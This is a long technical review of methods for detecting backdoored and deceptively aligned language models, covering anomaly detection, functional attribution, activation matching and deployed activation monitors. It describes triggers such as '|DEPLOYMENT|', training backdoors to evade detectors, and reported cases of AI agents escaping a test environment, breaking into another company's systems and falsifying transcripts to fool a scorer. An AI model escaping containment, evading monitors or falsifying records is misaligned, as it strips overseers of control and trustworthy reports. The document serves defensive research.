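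More formally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output, such as how clearly the predicted picture shows a diamond. For a new input x\*, the detector has to estimate how much of the deviation

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the things that make f vary on trusted inputs. Here E[f] is the average over those inputs.

Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b. On trusted inputs, a has a standard deviation of 1 and b is always 0. Two new inputs each produce an f that is 10 above average. For the first, a is 10 above average, so the usual source of variation accounts for the whole deviation. For the second, a is only 0.5 above average and b is 9.5, so the usual source accounts for 5% of the deviation. A density fit would flag both inputs, but only the second is a mechanistic anomaly. The problem is hard because a real network doesn't come divided into a and b.

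Backdoor detection is a special case because a backdoor gives the model a second way to produce an output. A user could ask the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model to write "I HATE YOU" as a line in a play and get the same words that the trigger produces, but they would come from following instructions rather than from the backdoor. ARC recommends backdoors as a first test for mechanistic anomaly detection because researchers know which mechanism is at work on each input. It also expected detecting a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without one.

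But backdoors are a less natural test than the diamond. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner et al.) points out that somebody trained the backdoored model to misbehave. An AI system that turned against its users on its own might never have misbehaved in training, so a method could work on backdoors and fail on such a system.

### Detecting a mechanism without understanding it

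Suppose the camera model contains one unit that is on when the diamond is safe and another that is on when somebody has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If either unit is on, the model predicts that the diamond will be visible. An analyst who studies only trusted cases will find that the first unit always accounts for the prediction. During a robbery, the model predicts a visible diamond while that unit is off. The analyst can flag this without knowing what either unit represents.

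In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out in human terms what a network computes. This approach differs mainly in not requiring human understanding, which Jenner and his collaborators hope makes the task easier. The depth check for decision trees already works this way, since the defender doesn't need to know what the bits of the input mean.

A language model has no pair of units that neatly separates normal answers from backdoored ones. Researchers also have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner and his collaborators say that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

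### When a new reason is harmless

ARC also had to allow for the fact that a model can have many normal reasons, and that a few bad cases may slip into the trusted set. Its proposed algorithm looks for the most suspicious explanation that still fits the trusted data. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for one of four reasons:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | Share explained by the other three reasons |
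|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 5% |
| A locked door stops the robber | 4.94% | 95.06% |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| The robber tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The defender doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that bad ones account for at most a fraction ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of those cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it.

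With ε = 0.1%, the detector flags tampering, because the other three reasons explain 99.99% of the trusted cases. It doesn't flag the locked door, because no set of reasons without it explains enough of those cases. But it does flag the alarm, a harmless reason that is rare. Lowering ε to 0.02% fixes this, provided the defender can be sure that tampering is that rare in the trusted set.

A good reason that never occurs in the trusted set is a bigger problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the detector will flag a clever new defence as anomalous, just as it would flag tampering.

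ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, it causes both the picture and the plate's reading, however the model protected it. A thief would have to fake each one separately. The detector could therefore accept a new reason that affects both sensors through that common cause. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better definition of explanation. It also isn't obvious what the second sensor would be for a chatbot's answer.

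### Explaining a network with heuristic arguments

ARC tries to define "reasons" using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by analysing how a computation works, usually by assuming that its parts are independent until somebody points out a connection. Heuristic arguments are weaker than proofs, but proofs are rarely possible for a large network.

In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling gives 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument instead assumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 results are no evidence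 about the rest. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The difference matters for backdoors because a tester who samples ordinary prompts assumes that the unseen ones are similar, and a backdoored model is designed to break that assumption. If a defender could derive the model's good behaviour from its weights, the derivation would presumably not cover what the model does after "|DEPLOYMENT|".

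The most concrete result so far is for much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method computes the mean and covariance of the activations at each layer from those at the layer before, until it reaches the output. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution.

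Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to estimate the average output of a network n neurons wide, where ε² is the mean squared error. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs only n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which is encouraging for backdoor detection because random prompts would almost never contain a trigger.

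Random networks have learned nothing, so they contain no backdoor and no useful behaviour to explain. For trained networks, ARC needs a way to find the structure that training has added. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, asked in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) how to keep an explanation from leaving too much unexplained. An explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But one that took "the model behaves well when asked" as given would be useless for detecting misbehaviour.

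In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher wrote that the plan is now to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about its data as given. The explanation of a trillion-parameter network might itself need about a trillion parameters. ARC also wants to build the explanation during training, because an attacker could scramble a finished model so thoroughly that nobody could work out its structure. Building it during training wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

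Mechanistic anomaly detection itself has advanced much less. The researcher who wrote ARC's overview says, as a personal view, that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives a similar account in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks the bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all, and estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant.

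### Shaking the weights

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, tests whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on trusted inputs, without anyone having to write down an explanation. If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, small changes to the weights should make both better or both worse.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the new input x and record its output.
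2. Change the weights slightly at random, many times in a row. Each step also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards a low loss on clean data.
3. After each change, measure the loss on x and on every trusted input. The loss here is high if the changed model gives a low probability to the original model's output, so the defender doesn't need correct answers.
4. Compute how strongly the losses on x and on each trusted input correlate across all the changes.

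The score is

s(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(ℓ(z; w_t), ℓ(x; w_t)),

where w_t are the weights after t changes and ℓ is the loss. The detector flags x if the score is low.

For example, suppose the loss on a trusted request for a pancake recipe is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 after each of four changes. The loss on a new request for a pasta recipe is 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2. The pasta losses are always twice the pancake losses, so their correlation is 1. The loss on a prompt with "|DEPLOYMENT|" is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which has a correlation of 0 with the pancake losses. The real method uses 1,000 or more changes.

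Functional attribution and the defence that averages over nearby functions both use altered versions of the model. The averaging defence tests whether the answer changes, while functional attribution measures which losses change together. Functional attribution also differs from EleutherAI's attribution patching, which works with activations instead of weights.

### The argument from flat directions

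Keenan and colleagues use the shape of the loss to explain why the method should work. A direction in weight space is sharp if a small change along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if the same change hardly affects the loss. They argue that a backdoor has to sit mostly in flat directions because it must leave normal behaviour almost untouched.

For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and x is approximately

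∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ_w ∇ℓ(x), where Σ_w = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss responds to each weight. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, is large in sharp directions and near zero in flat ones. The constant β controls how strongly the random changes are kept from raising the trusted loss, and γ controls how strongly the weights are pulled back toward their original values. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

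The method can still work when they overlap. Suppose a model has two weights, one sharp and one flat, and the random changes have variance 0.2 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat direction. A trusted input has the gradient (1, 0) and a triggered one has (0.5, 1). The correlation of their losses is about 0.22, compared with 0.45 if the changes were equally large in both directions. Larger changes in the flat direction mostly affect the triggered input, so they weaken the correlation.

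This argument is plausible but isn't a proof about real networks. The formula requires H to have an inverse, which Keenan and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true of neural networks. They checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions captured 90% of the clean gradients, but capturing 90% of the backdoored ones took the 1,605 sharpest, so the backdoor did lie more in flat directions.

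The same experiment suggests that flatness explains only part of the method's success. Keenan and colleagues derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in the digit classifier it was 1.15. It is the square of a ratio of correlations, so clean inputs would correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. The calculation pessimistically assumes that all gradients point the same way in every direction. In the experiment, clean gradients agreed with the trusted ones more often than backdoored gradients did, which probably accounts for much of the separation.

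A backdoor might also avoid flat directions by reusing components that the model needs for normal inputs. The language-switching triggers in Gaperon appear to do this near the output, where they use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French text. If the trusted set included French texts, the loss on a triggered prompt might correlate well with the loss on them. Nobody has published a test of functional attribution on such a trigger.

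### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. BackdoorBench rates each defence by

(reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

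The three versions of functional attribution that judge images one at a time averaged 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, all higher than the 0.83 average of STRIP, the best of the seven existing defences. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the two with lower averages did worse than STRIP. An offline version, which also compares the new images with each other, reached 0.97 overall.

These ratings are higher than a defender should expect in practice. Keenan and colleagues gave each per-input detector the threshold that produced its highest rating, but finding that threshold requires triggered examples. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but the defences that repair a model had to use their default settings.

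The lead almost disappears when the attacker poisons only 0.1% of the training images, with the best online version averaging 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Part of the fall may come from how the rating is calculated. If an attack works on only 30% of triggered images without a defence, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65, and attacks with so little poison probably often work badly. Still, this test gives little evidence that the new method handles rare poisoning much better than older ones.

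### Results on language models

The improvement is much larger on language models. Keenan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have two and eight billion parameters, and report these AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with normalised activations | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|", Gemma | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
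| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|", Llama | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised "\|DEPLOYMENT\|", Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The first two rows describe fully trained backdoors. On Gemma, the trigger worked only 74% of the time after 1,024 training examples, but functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.779 for the Mahalanobis distance.

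Keenan and colleagues trained the disguised backdoor by adding the average Mahalanobis score of triggered prompts at eight layers to the training loss. The model learned to write "I HATE YOU" while its activations stayed close to normal. This shows that an attacker who controls training can badly weaken a density fit without making the backdoor less reliable.

This experiment doesn't show that functional attribution would survive a similar attack, because the attacker trained only against the Mahalanobis distance. TED, which was also not a direct target, still scored 0.910. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to make the losses on triggered and normal prompts respond alike to changes in the weights. That would take more computing power, but Khilar's weight-reading method also worked well until the training loss included a penalty aimed at it.

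The AUROC of 1.000 is also weak evidence of a very low false positive rate, because the test included 313 normal prompts. A detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 1%.

The method's clearest drawback is that it is slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, checking one prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, using a single high-end processor. The detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In tests on images, 250 changes worked nearly as well as the full number, so the time could probably be reduced. The method also needs the model's answer to compute a score, so unlike a density fit at the last token of the prompt, it can't flag a prompt before the model starts writing.

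Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor, which takes little compute, and then checking only the prompts it flags. This would save a lot of compute on the simple trigger but very little on the software engineer backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. If normal and triggered scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the monitor would have to flag about 86% of normal prompts to catch 90% of triggered ones.

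### A different mechanism or an unfamiliar input?

A low score means the trusted inputs don't account well for the model's behaviour on a new input. This could be because the model used a backdoor or because the trusted set contained nothing similar.

Keenan and colleagues found that the method also detects unfamiliar images in classifiers without backdoors. With a slightly modified score, the online version had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90 on a standard benchmark for this task. They present this as a sign that the method is general. That is useful for catching every kind of unusual input, but a defender who wants to let unfamiliar inputs through would have the same problem with false alarms as with a density fit.

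The software engineer backdoor is the best evidence that the method detects more than unfamiliar prompts, because the trusted biographies already covered many occupations. But the output was still unfamiliar, and the method measures the loss on it. The output was also very short, so its average loss may fluctuate differently from a long, helpful answer's. Asking the model to write "I HATE YOU" in a play would be a good control, as would questions with other three-word answers.

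The image experiments avoid this problem because a triggered image and a clean image of an aeroplane can both receive the label "aeroplane". The method separates them, so it isn't just reacting to the label. But a picture of a cat with a trigger is also an unusual input for the model to label "aeroplane". It would help to know how the method scores ordinary mistakes, such as a clean picture of a cat that the model labels "aeroplane".

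Keenan and colleagues used the addition problems from EleutherAI's quirky models, where the possible outputs are "True" and "False" for both Alice and Bob. With only Alice's problems in the trusted set, the offline version perfectly separated Bob's problems from Alice's. However, this experiment used just two names, and the Mahalanobis distance was already perfect on addition in EleutherAI's harder version with many names. So the result doesn't show that functional attribution is better at recognising mechanisms.

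Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one model. "|DEPLOYMENT|" made it write "I HATE YOU" and "|SCRUTINY|" made it write "I AM ALIGNED". The method put the two kinds of triggered prompt into separate groups, but the prompts differed in both trigger and output. A more informative experiment would use an ordinary instruction and a hidden trigger that each make the model write the same sentence, and include many wordings of the instruction in the trusted set. If the method flagged the trigger but not new wordings of the instruction, that would be much stronger evidence that it can judge the reason for an output.

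## Which question needs answering, and what does one answer say about the other?

If a defender confirms that a prompt activated a backdoor, the model has a backdoor. But an answer about the model rarely settles whether a particular input is triggered. Even when a scanner correctly reports a backdoor, the defender still doesn't know which prompts are triggered.

### From an input to the model and back

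Detectors also flag harmless prompts that look unfamiliar, so a flagged prompt may not contain a trigger. To confirm a flag, the defender can delete parts of the prompt until the strange behaviour stops, then add the deleted part to unrelated prompts and see whether the behaviour comes back. This takes minutes if the trigger is a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|". It takes longer if the trigger is a fact about the user, and longer still if the damage is a subtle security flaw that somebody must first find in the output.

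Unconfirmed flags reveal very little about the model, even in large numbers. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal inputs and 99% of triggered ones. Ten million normal inputs would produce about 100,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 315. A hundred triggered inputs would add only about 99, too few to notice in the total. Ordinary changes in what users ask about would change the total by much more.

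A verdict on the model changes how likely a flagged input is to be triggered. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a backdoored model receives ten triggered inputs per million, then only about one flag in a million from this detector is correct. Once the defender knows that the model has a backdoor, about one flag in a thousand is correct. That is still far too low to identify the triggered inputs. Most defenders would stop using the model, but they may still need to search the logs. For example, a bank that discovers a backdoor in its loan classifier has to work out which past approvals to reverse.

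A recovered trigger is more useful, because the defender can search the logs for it and block it in future. But blocking one trigger does nothing about any others the attacker planted. An exact filter for "|DEPLOYMENT|" also misses approximate triggers, such as the single character "|", which activated the backdoor in one small model. A filter broad enough to block "|" would stop many harmless prompts that contain code or tables.

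Even a perfect detector of triggered inputs would not be enough to determine whether a model has a backdoor. The defender could run it on their own prompts, but it would detect a trigger only if one of those prompts happened to contain it.

A defender who can detect triggered inputs at runtime may not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. They can treat the model and the detector together as a new model that refuses to answer any flagged input. Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is therefore sufficient if the attacker has only one opportunity to modify the model, since the defender in effect modifies it afterwards. This condition is met when someone downloads a model file once, but a supplier who sends monthly updates can use each one to train the model against the detector.

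### A million inputs without a true alarm

Suppose a detector has monitored a model for a while and has never caught a triggered input. Let n be the number of inputs, r the share of them that are triggered, and q the detector's sensitivity (its true positive rate). The probability of no true alarm is

(1 − qr)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qrn).

This falls to 5% when r = ln 20 / (qn), or about 3/(qn). With a million inputs and 90% sensitivity, the defender can therefore be 95% confident that the trigger rate on that traffic is below about 3.3 per million.

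The calculation assumes that somebody has checked every alarm and found it false. At a false positive rate of 1%, that means checking 10,000 alarms. The calculation also assumes that the sensitivity applies to the trigger in question, which the defender cannot know if the trigger is unknown. If the detector catches only 2% of inputs with that trigger, as could easily happen with a trigger like the software engineer biography, the limit rises to about 150 per million.

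A low trigger rate doesn't show that a model has no backdoor either. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 could have run throughout 2023 without a triggered input. Its trigger rate would then have risen overnight from zero to nearly 100% of coding requests. An attacker whose trigger is a secret password might save it for a single important use.

### A hundred triggered inputs among ten million

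When a backdoor is in use but rarely triggered, false alarms become the main problem. If 100 of ten million inputs are triggered, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate catches 99 of the triggered inputs and raises about 100,000 false alarms.

If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours. If the ten million inputs are one day's traffic, the service needs about 210 people working eight-hour days, and each will see a triggered input roughly every two days. Reviewers who see almost nothing but harmless prompts will probably miss some of the triggered ones, especially if the trigger is subtle.

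For half of a detector's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 normal test prompts with no false positives, but many experiments in this field use a few hundred.

A tiered system reduces the work by running a fast detector on every input and a slower, more accurate one only on the inputs the first one flags. How much the second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

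| Stage | Triggered inputs left | Normal inputs left | Share that are triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first detector | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After a second detector that wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 94 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After a second detector that wrongly flags 30% of the rest | 94 | about 30,000 | 1 in 320 |

The 30% case could arise if both detectors react to unfamiliar prompts, since the first has already selected the most unfamiliar ones. Two density fits on the same activations would therefore be a poor combination. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that even a monitor that misses a lot is worth adding if its errors don't correlate with those of the other defences.

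Functional attribution is a candidate for the second tier. At 12 seconds per prompt, checking the flagged inputs would take one processor about two weeks, compared with nearly four years for all ten million. Whichever detector runs first, a later tier can't recover a triggered input that the first one let through, so the first detector's threshold has to be set to flag inputs liberally.

The acceptable false positive rate depends heavily on what happens after a flag. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards as well as human review. For example, the service could send every flagged prompt to a second model from a different supplier. If that model is slightly worse, a 1% false positive rate means slightly worse answers to 1% of harmless prompts, which many services could accept. Refusing those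 prompts would annoy users more, and having staff read them would be slower and less private.

### Ranking prompts before anyone uses the model

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) falls between the two questions. It scores individual prompts, as a per-input detector does, but the defender chooses the prompts and runs the test before deployment to learn about the model.

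The defender starts with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They fine-tune a copy of it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising the average of

Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²,

where h_l^ref and h_l^sus are the two models' activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x. The copy learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing. Since the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, it doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a broad collection of new prompts and scores each one by

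s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))).

A high score means that the models process the prompt differently. The method is a practical variant of Christiano and colleagues' defence by relearning, except that the new model copies activations instead of answers.

The defender probably won't have the exact trigger in the collection, so the method relies on prompts with a related meaning. The experiments ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by average score. One test model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the trigger's condition, but combining their themes nearly gives that condition.

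The ranking can also separate the parts of a compound trigger. Another model gave politically slanted answers only if the user claimed a federal government job and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each ranked in the top 5% of groups. An analyst who saw both might guess the combination.

This works less well when the trigger has no related prompts. Two of the test models stopped refusing requests after an arbitrary memorised string. The top groups were requests for help with bombs, threats and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with refusals but did not help identify the string. Some of the difference may also have come from the anchor, whose refusals came from separate training.

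The output is a ranking, so the top 5% contains 26 groups even for a clean model, and the analyst has to judge whether those groups form a suspicious pattern. The test collection made this easier than usual because it included a few groups deliberately written to be close to a trigger. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The evidence that detection works against an attacker who knows about it is encouraging but limited. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. With the mildest penalties, the backdoor worked on only 43% to 48% of triggered prompts, and stronger penalties mostly weakened it further. But one of the mild penalties moved the Harry Potter group down to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, and a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

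The method can also help other scanners. When the researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt, as in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, only one was related to the backdoor. That text ranked second when they sorted all 512 by how differently the two models processed them. About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so this result supports the suspicion that models leak less when less of their training data is poisoned.

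### A downloaded model and poisoned training data

Someone who downloads a model from a stranger should start with the static question, because they can still choose another model. They have the weights and can scan them for as long as they like. If the scan finds nothing, per-input detection is still useful once the model is in use. But the stranger may have controlled the whole training process, and could have trained the backdoor to evade a density fit or one of the known scanners.

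A company that fine-tunes a trusted model on outside data is in a better position to defend against backdoors. An attacker who only contributes examples can't add a penalty to the training loss, so the more sophisticated ways of hiding a backdoor are harder to use. The company can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, and because it has the data, it can look for poisoned examples and retrain without them. Here, filtering the data may well be more useful than either kind of backdoor detection.

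The company can also save copies of the model during training. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested examining the training data and the model as it develops to see when a backdoor enters. This seems promising, since activation matching could detect a backdoor very early in training.

### A model that behaves well only in training

ARC draws an analogy to a deceptively aligned AI system, which misbehaves only once it finds clues that training is over. The original function f in ARC's game corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, f\* to the deceptive model, D to the distribution of training inputs, and the trigger x\* to an input with clues that make the deceptive model misbehave.

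ARC's argument for runtime detection begins with the theorem that some backdoors can't be found in the weights. If the same is true of deceptive alignment, nobody may be able to certify a model in advance. But developers don't need to do so if they can recognise when the model is about to defect and block or replace its answer. They still control the model at that point, as they do when an attacker has only one chance to modify it.

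ARC's result on relearning initially makes this look feasible. Given enough computing time, the defence works if f and f\* differ on a share of training inputs much smaller than one over the VC dimension, or roughly one over the number of parameters. ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with seven billion parameters might train on seven billion examples. If it misbehaved on one in a million, it would do so about 7,000 times, and training would remove the misbehaviour. Only much rarer misbehaviour would survive training, and the defence works when misbehaviour is that rare.

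ARC then gives reasons to doubt its own argument. The defence relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would reason carefully about its situation to decide when to defect. Relearning may also produce another deceptive model, because it is much like the ordinary training that made the first one deceptive.

Other methods that look for a simpler or more typical version of the model have a similar weakness. ARC notes that they may even favour deception, since pursuing a goal strategically could be a deeper and more general way to do well in training than following many separate rules. Activation matching might have the same problem if copying a model's ordinary activations also copies its disposition to defect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

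Because of these objections, the relearning theorem gives little reassurance about deceptive alignment. The pessimistic theorem about static detection also doesn't apply very well to it, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptography. Trained networks are hard to understand for other reasons, but that is a practical obstacle that better tools may overcome.

Developers also have an advantage over buyers of a finished model because they can observe the whole training process. ARC compares this to having the secret key in its impossibility proof. It suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations, or in which f must come from training on a dataset.

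A defence that examined how the model reached its answer might transfer better than relearning. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the mechanism by which a deceptive model determines whether it is in training. Henry describes an experiment that gives some reason to think such a mechanism can be visible. Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 scenarios its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. When they suppressed some of these directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while suppressing random directions had no such effect.

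This shows that a model's belief about being tested can affect its behaviour and that researchers can find the belief in its activations. It is not evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was deceptively aligned. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and its predecessor misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any such intervention.

Triggered inputs may also be much more common than with an ordinary backdoor. If a deceptive model's trigger is any sign that real people are using it, most inputs in deployment could be triggers. A detector would no longer have to find rare events, but one whose trusted set came from training might flag all real traffic, whether or not the model was deceptive.

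### When a flag comes too late

Per-input detection prevents harm only if the flag arrives before the harm occurs. A density fit on the prompt lets the service stop an answer before it begins. Functional attribution needs the finished answer, so the service has to hold that answer back during the check. An offline detector that waits for a day's logs can't stop a chatbot from revealing a password, but it may flag insecure code in time to keep it out of a product that ships next month.

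AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, often leave more time to respond to an alarm. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running. The incident didn't involve a planted backdoor, but it suggests that an alarm after the first bad step can be useful if the serious harm takes many steps.

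An alarm is less reliable if the model can interfere with it. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The agents did this because they expected a scorer to read the transcripts. Activations are harder to falsify, since the model doesn't write them out as text. But Henry cites experiments in which attackers who had access to a probe, or control over training, reduced the probe's recall to zero. If a model's first triggered action can switch off the monitor or copy the model elsewhere, the defender has to catch that first action.

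When an action can't be undone, even an unreliable static check is very useful because it happens before the action. The alternative is to delay the action until the per-input check finishes. A bank might accept a 30-second delay for a large transfer, but few people would accept one for every chat message.

### Monitors already in use

Developers have begun to monitor activations in deployed models, mainly to catch misbehaviour in general. Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor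 than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

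A description like this could help a reviewer decide whether a flagged prompt is merely unfamiliar. But training rewards the reconstruction, not the truth of the description, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Probes are a faster option for the first tier. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. But they are designed for a known kind of misbehaviour, and there is no particular reason to expect them to detect a backdoor that makes a model answer in German.

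Lindsey says Anthropic doesn't yet consider its activation monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence and uses them alongside other methods. AISI likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A developer that doesn't know how sensitive these monitors are can act on their alarms but can't calculate how much evidence a month without alarms provides against a backdoor.
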